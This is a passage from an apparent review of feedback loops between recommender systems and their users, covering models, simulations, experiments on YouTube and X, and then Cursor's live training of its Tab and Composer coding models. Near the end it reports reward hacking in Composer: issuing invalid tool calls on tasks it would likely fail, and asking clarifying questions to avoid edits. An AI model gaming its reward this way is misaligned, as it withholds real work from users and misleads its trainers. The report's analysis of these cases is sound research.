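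As a remedy, Shashidhar and colleagues propose training the classifier to have equal error rates for both groups, and they report that this reduces the bias in their experiments. In the example with N = 1 and C = 0.5, giving each group the same total weight in training would be enough, because the niche pull of 1 would then exceed the mainstream pull of 0.5 for any value of p. Equal weights are not always enough, since the groups in the baseline simulation start with equal weight and niche users leave anyway. Any such correction must also be made while there are still niche users to learn from.

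### Groups that compete for accuracy

In that model, both groups can stay because each responds only to its own treatment. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) assume instead that a group's share of users grows when it receives more accurate predictions than other groups do. A group that gets 85 per cent accuracy then loses share if another gets 90. This might describe a service that spreads by word of mouth, where the most satisfied group recruits fastest.

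Suppose an operator can choose between two classifiers. One is right for 90 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, and the other has the figures reversed. If A makes up 60 per cent of users, the first classifier is right 82 per cent of the time overall and the second 78 per cent. The operator picks the first, and A's share then grows, which increases the first classifier's advantage. If B had started with the majority, B would have come to dominate instead.

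Saig and Rosenfeld prove that, in general, when the operator always deploys the most accurate classifier available, every stable outcome has a single surviving group. For any fixed classifier, overall accuracy changes linearly with the groups' shares of the population. The best achievable accuracy at each mix is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. The population moves up this curve, which is highest at the ends, where one group makes up the whole population. A mixed population can be in equilibrium, but any small disturbance pushes it away.

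Practical training methods do not maximise accuracy exactly, which can allow groups to coexist. Saig and Rosenfeld showed this with MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Group A had mostly even digits and group B mostly odd ones, and 20 per cent of the labels on each group's common digits were wrong. A network that memorised its training data learned these errors. Each group's common digits had clean labels in the other group's data, so each group benefited from the other's presence. The two settled into a stable mixture with an accuracy of 80.4 per cent, where the wrong labels limited the maximum to 84 per cent.

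Coexistence can also be unstable even when it is beneficial. In a second test, one group consisted of CIFAR-10 images and the other of horizontally flipped CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on an equal mixture reached 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for one trained on a single group, yet the larger group's share always grew. An operator who knows the desired mixture can stabilise it by training as if the population had deviated in the opposite direction. If the target is 50 per cent and group A has grown to 60, the operator weights the examples as if A were at 40. This replaces the reinforcing response described in the first section with an opposing one. The accuracies in these tests came from real networks, but the population changes were simulated.

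The paper also covers a classifier that is trained once and never updated, the extreme case of users changing faster than the classifier. The group with the highest initial accuracy then takes over. So when the classifier is optimal, only one group survives at either extreme, whether the classifier or the users change much faster, though retraining can change which group that is.

The stable mixture in the digit experiment does depend on fast retraining, because a classifier trained mostly on group A works better for group B than for group A. If the operator froze the classifier until the population settled, B would take over almost completely. Retraining on B's data would then favour A, and the population would keep swinging between the two as long as a few members of each remained. The section on oscillation described this overshoot from waiting too long to retrain.

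These outcomes can take a long time. Suppose a frozen classifier is right for 91 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B, and each group grows in proportion to the classifier's accuracy on it. Group A then takes about 200 rounds to grow from 50 to 90 per cent of users. Saig and Rosenfeld stress that their theorems describe only the limit, and that real people belong to several groups at once.

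Their result also complicates fairness audits, because all surviving groups get equal accuracy at any resting point. An auditor who finds equal accuracy among current users may be looking at those who remained after the badly served ones left.

### Tastes that follow the recommendations

People who stay may change what they like. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a linear bandit, an algorithm that predicts a rating as a weighted sum of an item's features and sometimes shows items with lower predicted ratings to learn more. Each recommendation moves the user's taste slightly towards the item shown, but the algorithm fits its weights to all past ratings as if tastes never changed.

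The algorithm shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × predicted rating). At a = 0 it recommends at random, and as a increases it concentrates on the items with the highest predicted ratings.

The case of one feature and two items, at −1 and +1, shows how the loop works. Let s be the user's taste and θ the algorithm's estimate of it. The average item shown is then tanh(aθ), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the equations of Lankireddy and colleagues reduce to

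θ' = s − θ

s' = ρ[tanh(aθ) − s]

where ρ (rho) is the speed of taste change relative to learning. This is the two-equation loop from the first section with the straight-line response kθ replaced by a curve. Near neutral, the response strength k equals a. With a = 2, for example, a user with an estimated taste of 0.1 sees the +1 item 60 per cent of the time. The average item shown is then about 0.2, twice as far from neutral as the user.

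If a is below 1, every user ends at neutral, whatever their original taste. If a is above 1, neutral is unstable and users move to one of two opposite positions (±0.66 for a = 1.2 and ±0.96 for a = 2). Less exploration therefore polarises users, but more exploration erases their differences by drawing everyone to the average of the available items.

Lankireddy and colleagues prove that, for any set of items, there is a single resting point if a is small enough. The limit their proof sets on a can be much lower than necessary. In their three-item example the limit is 1, but three simulated users with different initial tastes still converged to the same point at a = 7. At a = 8 they ended at different points. The thesis also states that every resting point is stable, but its proof leaves out how a changed estimate affects what the algorithm recommends next. When that effect is included, the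 neutral point in the two-item case is unstable for every a above 1.

At every resting point for a single user, θ equals s, so the algorithm ends up estimating the user's taste accurately, even though it wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed. As with the house prices in the last section, prediction errors don't reveal that the algorithm helped create the taste it predicts.

### Many users with shared weights

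A real service cannot learn about each user in isolation, so Lankireddy and colleagues extend the model to many users who share one set of weights. The algorithm distinguishes users by their recorded features, which may be too few to represent everyone's taste. The paper gives two cases in which the algorithm can still learn every taste. Either there are as many independent features as users, or the features satisfy a linear constraint, which the operator can arrange by adding a constant 1 to each user's features.

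The second case works for any number of users, but it allows a resting point at which all users have the same taste. In a simulation of 100 users with such features, everyone came to prefer the same item, compared with about 70 users when the features were random. The algorithm learned the users' tastes partly because they had become simpler.

Infrequent visitors are especially likely to lose their own tastes. In another simulation, users 1 and 3 had almost identical features. When user 3 made 2 per cent of the visits, the algorithm gave both users the same recommendations, and their tastes converged. When each made 49 per cent of the visits, the algorithm learned to distinguish them, and their tastes stayed apart. A niche user who stays with a service may therefore develop mainstream tastes, and the operator would see no departure in the logs.

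### The speed of taste change

Lankireddy and colleagues find that ρ does not affect the set of resting points. Their simulations with ρ at 0.01 and at 10 took different paths to the same resting point. This agrees with the section on drift, where speed did not affect whether a reinforcing loop was stable.

But when there are two possible end points, the speeds can decide which one a user reaches. Suppose a = 2, the user leans slightly positive (s = 0.2), and the algorithm starts with a wrong estimate of −0.3, perhaps carried over from similar users. If the algorithm is fast (ρ = 0.01), it corrects its estimate long before the user's taste has moved, then amplifies that taste until it settles at 0.96. If the algorithm is slow (ρ = 10), the user's taste follows the early recommendations before the algorithm can correct its estimate, and ends at −0.96.

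The speed also determines whether these end points matter in practice. Both sides in the model take steps that shrink like 1/t, where t counts the recommendations, so time in the smooth equations is the logarithm of t. At a = 2 and ρ = 1, a small lean doubles each time the number of recommendations grows about fivefold. At ρ = 0.01, each doubling would require more than 10³⁰ times as many recommendations. If users change that slowly and become ever harder to influence, polarisation is certain in theory but would take longer than a human lifetime. If their sensitivity stopped shrinking, the lean would grow exponentially with the number of recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues justify the shrinking steps with evidence that established preferences stabilise, and they suggest constant steps as a natural next question.

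### Opinions that move before the recommender has learned

In some models, the user changes faster than the recommender from the start. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) describes a news reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1 and who receives articles that argue for either extreme. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's initial opinion, their current opinion and the position of the latest article. The reader is more likely to click on articles they agree with, but every headline influences them whether they click or not.

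The recommender compares the click rates of the two kinds of article over the whole past. It shows the more successful kind with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The reader's opinion then settles, on average, at

(αo₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε))/(α + γ)

where o₀ is the initial opinion, α its weight and γ the weight of the latest article. The sign depends on which kind of article wins. The table uses a mildly positive reader (o₀ = 0.3) and weights of 0.15 for both α and γ, as in one of the paper's simulations.

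| ε | Final opinion if positive articles win | Final opinion if negative articles win | Click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 77% and 64% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 64% and 55% |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |

Making recommendations more random moderates readers' opinions but reduces clicks, so a platform paid by the click has a reason to avoid it. When the recommender comes to favor negative articles, it can reverse a reader's original view.

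Such a reversal depends on the reader's opinion changing quickly. Ten articles of one kind bring the opinion to within 3 per cent of its resting value, while the recommender's click rates respond less and less to new clicks because they are averages over the whole past. At the start, the recommender shows one article of each kind. In about one case in eight, this reader ignores the positive article and clicks on the negative one. The recommender then favours negative articles, and the reader's opinion can turn negative before later clicks correct the mistake, after which negative articles do get more clicks.

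If α and γ were both a hundred times smaller, the two possible end points would not change, because they depend only on the ratio of the weights. But the recommender would have time to learn that the reader clicks on 65 per cent of positive articles and 35 per cent of negative ones, so the reader's opinion would almost always end at 0.60. Opinions would therefore still become more extreme if the recommender learned faster than the reader changed, but most of the reversals would disappear.

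*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) extends this model to many users and a range of content. In its simulations, populations that started out neutral were the most susceptible to polarisation, and showing users posts that were popular with others reduced polarisation.

### Dislike and boredom

Rossi and colleagues assume that people move towards whatever they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a user's taste and an item as vectors of length 1, so the user's affinity for the item is the cosine of the angle between them. Each recommendation changes the taste in proportion to this affinity.

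The recommender can then get high ratings by repeating any item that the user likes even slightly. With a step size of 0.1, a user whose affinity for an item starts at 0.1 reaches 0.9 after 32 recommendations. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that the recommender identified the user's original tastes. If it always shows each user the closest available item, users whose tastes start near the same item converge on it, and the differences between them disappear. This happens whether the recommender fixes its choice at the start or updates it after every rating, because each recommendation moves the user's tastes closer to that item, so it remains the closest.

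Dean and Morgenstern therefore look for recommendations that leave tastes unchanged. They alternate at random among items on different sides of the user's taste, so that the pulls balance. For two items at equal angles from the taste, this works if each is less than 45 degrees away. At wider angles, the mixture reinforces the difference between the items more than what they share, and small deviations grow. The proof also assumes that the user's sensitivity shrinks over time, because the taste keeps fluctuating if sensitivity stays constant.

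Here the choice of reference matters more than the speed of learning. The method targets the user's initial taste, which the operator has to infer from early ratings while the recommendations are already changing it. If the recommender instead kept re-estimating the taste and centred its mixture on the latest estimate, every random shift would become the new target. This is the k = 1 case from the section on drift, where nothing corrects these shifts.

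Boredom moves tastes away from the recommendations, which makes k negative. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of highly similar recommendations. If k is below −1, a recommender that retrains fully after boredom has set in will swing between too much jazz and too little, while one that updates in small, frequent steps will settle, as explained in the section on oscillation. Conclusions about boredom therefore depend on how fast the recommender updates, unlike conclusions about tastes that move towards the recommendations. The same person might get bored within hours and acquire a lasting taste for jazz over years, so the sign of k could depend on how long the operator waits before measuring it.

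### Users who ration their clicks

People can also notice that a platform is influencing them and limit their use of it. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user whose opinion moves towards content they click on and drifts back to its original value when they do not click. They assume in their proofs that the platform keeps recommending the same position.

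Someone who always clicks ends up with an opinion between their original one and the recommended one. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.3 and the current one 0.2, a person who starts at −1 and always sees content at +1 ends at 0.25. Someone who gradually stops clicking returns to −1, but gives up whatever they enjoyed on the platform. A third strategy is to check one's opinion at regular intervals and click less only if it has moved by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the same person ends between −1 and −0.5 and may continue to use the platform.

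The platform is frozen in this analysis, so the user adapts faster, but the third strategy would also work against a platform that adapts quickly. The user can reduce their clicking only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, after which their opinion returns to its starting point. So from some check onwards, the drift must stay within the tolerance, whatever the platform recommends.

This protection requires users to remember what they originally thought, which may be hard after years of gradual change. It also requires that content they do not click on does not affect them. If headlines alone change opinions, as Rossi and colleagues assume, people who limit their clicks will find that their opinions still drift.

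## What simulations and platform data show about recommender feedback loops

The recommender models in the last section are simple enough to analyse with equations. Simulations can add thousands of users, real purchase histories and the algorithms that services use, but the simulated users still follow rules that the researchers wrote. Experiments with real people avoid that weakness, but the researchers seldom control how the recommender learns.

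### Popularity that depends on early luck

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users and 200 items with two models. The "teacher" contains each user's true probability of choosing each item, and the "student" estimates those probabilities from users' choices. In each of 200 rounds, the recommender offers every user one new item, the users accept or decline it according to the teacher's probabilities, and the student retrains on the results.

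A greedy recommender always offers the item that the student model predicts is most likely to be chosen. Under this strategy, an item's popularity varied widely between runs and was only weakly related to how much users liked it.

The amount of starting data helps explain this. The student begins with 0.1 per cent of all user–item pairs, or 800 observations, four per item. An item that half of all users would accept has a 1 in 16 chance of starting with four refusals. A greedy recommender would then rarely recommend it and so collect little evidence that could correct the mistake.

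Burghardt and Lerman made popularity more stable by recommending a random item 10 per cent of the time and the student model's top choice otherwise. With 4,000 users, each item gets about two random trials per round, so an unlucky item has about 20 new observations after ten rounds. They also tested a fully random recommender and an "oracle" that knew the true probabilities and so showed the best possible performance.

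Users' tastes never change in this simulation, so the instability comes entirely from the data the recommender collects. It is also temporary, because by round 200 every user has seen the whole catalogue and an item's total popularity no longer depends on the order of recommendations. The earlier rounds are more realistic, because users of a real service see only a tiny part of what it offers.

### Broader baskets, narrower demand

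People also buy the same things repeatedly. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated this behaviour using the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommendation algorithms, retrained each monthly for 24 simulated months, and repeated every simulation five times. The adoption rate, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent, is the chance that a user picks from a list of 20 recommendations instead of choosing independently.

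They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread equally over all items and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. On the Amazon data, demand usually became more concentrated as adoption increased. With an algorithm called SpectralCF, the coefficient for all customers together rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption, and the overlap between customers' purchase histories more than doubled. Yet with most algorithms, each customer's own purchases were slightly more evenly spread at full adoption than at zero.

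Both can happen at once. Suppose four shoppers each buy ten items a month. Each has a different favourite, and all of them also buy some coffee. A recommender then leads each shopper to replace three purchases of their favourite with coffee.

| | Each shopper buys | Gini for each shopper | Total sales of the four favourites and coffee | Gini for total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of the favourite, 2 coffee | 0.3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
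| After | 5 of the favourite, 5 coffee | 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 | 0.3 |

Every shopper's basket is now more balanced, but coffee's share of all sales has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Coffee was also the top seller in one of the Amazon simulations with SpectralCF. It sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent.

The Last.fm results were different. Individual listening became much more evenly spread as adoption increased, but total demand changed little, and the overlap between listeners grew by 15 per cent at most. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners. With SpectralCF, people mainly spread their listening differently across music they already played, so a lower Gini coefficient did not mean they were discovering more new music.

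These comparisons use the state of each simulation after two years. Within each run, individual consumption became steadily less diverse on both data sets, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. However, diversity fell at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the only cause.

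Another possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of a user's options from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone. The measure itself may also contribute. If someone buys coffee and one new product every month, their Gini coefficient rises from 0 after the first month to 0.42 after a year, even though their habits have not changed, because the coffee purchases add up while each new product counts once.

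The choice of algorithm may also contribute more than repeated retraining to the concentration of total demand. In a test before the simulation began, the three algorithms that later concentrated Amazon demand the most recommended only 2, 4 and 7 per cent of the items, while the other five recommended between 39 and 71 per cent. Running the same algorithms without retraining would show how much retraining adds to the concentration.

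Demand grew more concentrated over the two years, but at a slowing rate, which Barlacchi and colleagues take as a sign that the system is settling. This is weak evidence, because the Gini coefficient used to measure concentration cannot exceed 1 and would have to level off even if one item were taking over the market.

### Noisy users and forgotten interests

One might expect erratic users to break a feedback loop, because their clicks would mislead the recommender. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, show that noise alone is not enough. In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number that starts between −1 and 1, and a higher number makes a click more likely. An interest of zero gives a click probability of one half. Each click on a recommended item raises the interest by 0.005 on average, and each refusal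 lowers it by the same amount. If p is the click probability, the expected change per recommendation is

0.005 × (2p − 1)

A feedback loop exists, by one definition, if a user's interests grow without limit. An interest of 1 gives a click probability of 0.73, so it grows by about 0.0023 per recommendation. If the user's mood adds a random amount between −3 and 3 each time, the average click probability falls to 0.65 and growth slows to 0.0015. With moods between −10 and 10, growth slows to 0.0005. It never stops, because moods that average zero cannot bring the average click probability of a positive interest down to one half.

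Forgetting does limit the loop. If the user has a 1 per cent chance in each round of losing an interest and having a new random value replace it, the average interest stays below about 0.5, or a click probability of 62 per cent. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 5 and the click probability can exceed 99 per cent. Forgetting works because, unlike noise, it pulls interests back towards their starting values, as outside data do for the drifting loop in the first section.

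The proofs assume that the recommender keeps showing the same items, but the results also held when Khritankov and Pilkevich simulated four strategies, some of which changed their selections, for 2,000 to 5,000 rounds. Two of the strategies do not learn. One picks items at random, and the other is given the user's true interests from the start. Interests kept growing under both, though more slowly under random choice. The growth therefore comes from the assumption that every click strengthens an interest by the same amount, however strong it already is, whereas a real person's interest presumably has a limit.

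### Checking convergence with eigenvalues

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) simulates a social network in which recommendations influence whom people follow. Most of the experiments have 100 users and run for 50 steps, with retraining every five steps. A user's satisfaction rises after a post that matches their interests and falls after one that does not.

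To check whether the system settles, they approximated it with linear equations near its resting point and calculated the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of largest magnitude, like the factor per round in the first section, gives the rate at which small disturbances eventually shrink or grow. With the default settings it was 0.87, so about a quarter of a disturbance remains after ten steps. When bad matches affected satisfaction more than 1.8 times as strongly as good ones, the eigenvalue rose to 1.12, which doubles a disturbance about every six steps. In those simulations, average satisfaction fell from around 0.5 to 0.1 by step 100.

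The resting point consists of average satisfaction, how densely users are connected, and how tightly they cluster. None of these describes what the recommender has learned, so the eigenvalue can't be used to predict whether faster retraining would make the system unstable. The simulated networks resemble samples from the social network Bluesky, with errors of 3 to 6 per cent on most measures. But stability depends on how strongly users react to bad posts, and matching the network's structure does not test that.

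In separate runs of 200 steps, the main measures settled only after about step 80, so the 50-step experiments end too early to show the final state. This affects the paper's main finding, about when a platform introduces recommendations. In most passages, starting at step 40 instead of step 10 is reported to reduce clustering by about 10 per cent, but in some the comparison is reversed. By step 50, the late group had received recommendations for only 10 steps and the early group for 40, so part of the difference may disappear with time. The effect was also smaller in larger networks, at 6 per cent with 5,000 users.

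### Correcting ratings for what users were shown

People mostly rate what a recommender shows them, and the recommender uses earlier ratings to choose what to show. Suppose that 100 listeners would give a jazz album 5 stars and another 100 would give it 1, so the true average is 3. A recommender that can roughly predict their tastes offers it to 90 of the fans and 10 of the others. The ratings it collects average 4.6. If it trains on these ratings without correcting for who was offered the album, it will overrate the album for listeners it knows little about.

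*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) aims to estimate the rating a person would give an item if the system showed it to them regardless of its own predictions. The correction first divides each rating's weight by the probability that the system would recommend that item to that person. In the jazz example, each fan's rating then counts 1/0.9 times and each of the others counts ten times. Both groups have a total weight of 100, and the average returns to 3. The method resembles the proposal in the section on drift to give less weight to crime records from heavily patrolled districts, and it has the same drawback that a few heavily weighted data points can make the estimate noisy.

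The simple version fails if a service never recommends the same item to someone twice, because it divides by the probability of a recommendation, which is zero once the person has seen the item. Krauth and colleagues instead use ratings from rounds in which the recommendation was still possible. This assumes that a person would give the same rating in any round. If ratings would change, they suggest adding a model of changing preferences. Even then, the correction would only estimate current tastes more accurately, and would not undo any influence that earlier recommendations had on them.

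In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, repeated ten times, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, or 9 per cent, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. A preset rule chose the items and the researchers trained the model on the resulting data afterwards, so the corrected model did not choose what users saw next. The 9 per cent therefore shows only how much better a model can learn from biased data.

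Two other simulations included the full loop, retraining the model in every round. The correction made predictions more accurate in both, although a model that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items was usually more accurate still. The correction made recommendations to different users less alike in one simulation and more alike in the other. Learning from random items also made them more alike in the second simulation, so the feedback loop had apparently been keeping them varied. Comparing against random data in this way shows whether feedback caused an effect, which can't be determined from the similarity of recommendations alone.

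### Experiments with real people

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the common worry that recommenders make political views more extreme. Its four experiments had nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly on the same side as the video they had just watched.

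*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version covering three of the experiments. In these, slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. The researchers stress that the design does not address long-term exposure or people who are especially easy to influence.

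In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, each participant watched up to five videos in one session, for 23 minutes on average. Participants took the first survey a week before the session and the last one right after it, so the study covers a week but only minutes of exposure, which is far too short to detect a slow response. The recommendation rules also stayed fixed, so the experiments tested how people react to a recommender but not how it learns from them.

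An audit by Hosseinmardi, Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender's role in the loop using bots that first copied real users' viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots consumed less partisan content than those users did. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Ribeiro's conclusion that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do.

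*YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that after a bot switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations took about 30 videos to shift as well, or three days for someone who watches ten a day. The homepage adapted more slowly. These figures suggest that YouTube's recommender is on the fast side of the loop, but the audit used bots, so it could not measure how quickly people's beliefs change.

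### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because users had been able to choose their feed beforehand, the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

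Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

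Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions, even though this part of the experiment had three times as many participants. The accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users kept following them after turning it off. Since a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, earlier recommendations still affect what appears in it.

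This could also explain why an earlier experiment that replaced algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes. In the terms of the first section, removing the model does not immediately return the environment to its earlier state. However, the people who had chosen X's chronological feed may simply have opinions that are easier to move than those of people who kept the default.

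Seven weeks was long enough to detect changes in opinions about current events and in whom people follow. It may not have been long enough for party identification to change, or for opinions to revert after the algorithm was turned off. An attitude with a timescale of one year would complete only about 13 per cent of its eventual shift in that time. The experiment also involved too few people to change what X's algorithm learned from its millions of users. It therefore measured how individuals respond to an existing recommender, whereas the simulations let both the users and the recommender change.

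Most of the simulations measure consumption, so the large effects in some of them are compatible with the small effects on beliefs. Liu and colleagues found that recommendations could change what people watched without much effect on their opinions. A service could therefore concentrate demand on a few items even if its users' political views hardly changed.

### Which studies varied the retraining interval

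None of these studies compared several retraining intervals, although much of the theory concerns how fast the model learns relative to its users.

| Study | Retraining | Length | Was the interval varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burghardt and Lerman | every round | 200 rounds | no |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | monthly | 24 months | no |
| Khritankov and Pilkevich | every round, for the two strategies that learn | 2,000 to 5,000 rounds | no |
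| Koley and Digrajkar | every 5 steps | 50 steps | only compared with no retraining |
| Krauth and colleagues | every round in the full-loop simulations | many rounds | no |
| Liu and colleagues | none | one session | no |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own schedule | 7 weeks | no |

Koley and Digrajkar came closest to measuring how the retraining interval affects users. Without retraining, their recommender's AUC, the ranking measure from the first section, fell from 0.85 to 0.71 by step 50. This shows how quickly the model became outdated, but not how the interval affects users.

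The retraining interval could matter even when users' tastes are fixed. If Burghardt and Lerman had retrained every ten rounds, the model would have based its first ten recommendations to every user on only the four starting observations per item. When demand follows recommendations, as in the Amazon simulation, the theory of drift suggests that the interval should affect how fast demand concentrates but not whether the loop is stable. The program that Barlacchi and colleagues used already has a setting for the interval, so running it with daily, monthly and yearly retraining would test this directly.

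## Language models updated from the reactions of their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, varies the retraining interval that the recommender studies left fixed. It has been shortening the five-hour cycle in which its coding model Composer learns from programmers' reactions, and expects to lengthen it later. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other providers train on fixed data sets or pay people to label examples, and release a new model only every few months.

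### Weights, memory and prompts

A chatbot can also adapt to a user without any training. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a model can use a user's complaint to improve its last answer, but the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer in the text the model reads. A stored memory or an edited prompt makes the change last by putting a record of it back into that text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback after deployment while their weights (the parameters θ) stay frozen.

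In the two-equation loop, a private memory acts like a separate θ for each user, and this θ can change within one conversation. A weight update changes a θ that all users share, so one person's reaction can alter the answers other users get.

Several projects update the weights of deployed models. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) deploys a model, collects its experience in use, updates its weights with lessons drawn from that experience, and redeploys it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents software that updates a code-completion model while people use it. The software counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not accepted it within ten seconds, so training can penalize a good suggestion that the programmer was slow to read.

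*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on recorded chats. It compares the model's original reply with the reply the model would have given after seeing the user's next message. This training improved the model's scores on standard tests. However, the chats contain people's reactions to earlier models, so the updated model does not affect the data it learns from.

### How Cursor trains on live reactions

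Cursor first used live training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when p is above 25 per cent. After this training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and programmers accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

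Tab's training method varies the model's behaviour at random, then raises the probability of choices that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of the others. The calculation is valid only for choices made by the version being trained. Suppose an old version asked too few questions, and users reacted better when it asked more. If the current version already asks enough, training on the old data would still make it ask more. Cursor therefore releases each new version of Tab and collects fresh reactions before the next training step. The release and collection take 1.5 to 2 hours.

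Composer follows the same principle on larger tasks. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues warned in March 2026 that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Software in the editor records how users respond, and the company converts their responses into rewards. It releases the adjusted model only if tests show no significant decline.

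Live data give a noisy signal. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, explains that a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation. Comparing these attempts distinguishes good work from an easy task. A real request gives only one attempt, so Cursor needs large batches. Failed experiments also waste real users' time, and a poor model would attract too few users to learn from. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulated coding sessions first, then refines it using live reactions.

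Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the updated Composer 1.5 did better on all three measures they report.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

The baseline rates are not reported. If 10 per cent of replies drew a complaint before and the change is relative, the new figure would be about 9.7 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from the shorter wait instead of better code.

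### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Composer uses tool calls, which are commands for actions such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, which in this kind of training has the same effect as giving the example a reward of 0. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In the example, an invalid call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for a real attempt.

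The same arithmetic is useful in Tab, where a reward of 0 for showing nothing teaches the model to withhold poor suggestions.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking is often reasonable, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

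Jackson and colleagues do not describe the quirk, but a reward that scores each edit against the average edit could have this effect. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent. The average is 50, so the model learns to ask questions instead of editing on the two hardest kinds. The average for the remaining edits rises to 70, which puts the 50 per cent tasks below average. Once the model stops editing those, the average rises to 80, and it stops editing the 70 per cent tasks as well, leaving only the easiest fifth of tasks. A fixed threshold like Tab's 25 per cent would have excluded only the hardest fifth.

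Composer probably changes faster than the programmers who use it. If programmers take a month to change how they work, Composer could go through up to 144 versions in that time. But neither failure required programmers to change. The rewards would have favoured broken calls and questions even with the same requests and reactions every day. The model was drifting towards a badly chosen target, and the drift did not depend on the response strength k.

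If Cursor had left the second failure in place, the behavior of both the programmers and the model could have drifted. Programmers who kept getting questions might have taken their difficult tasks to another tool, leaving Composer with little data to relearn those edits. They might also have started to write more detailed requests, which would have made edits safer and raised the editing rate again. Jackson and colleagues report neither response.

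### Whether real users expose cheating

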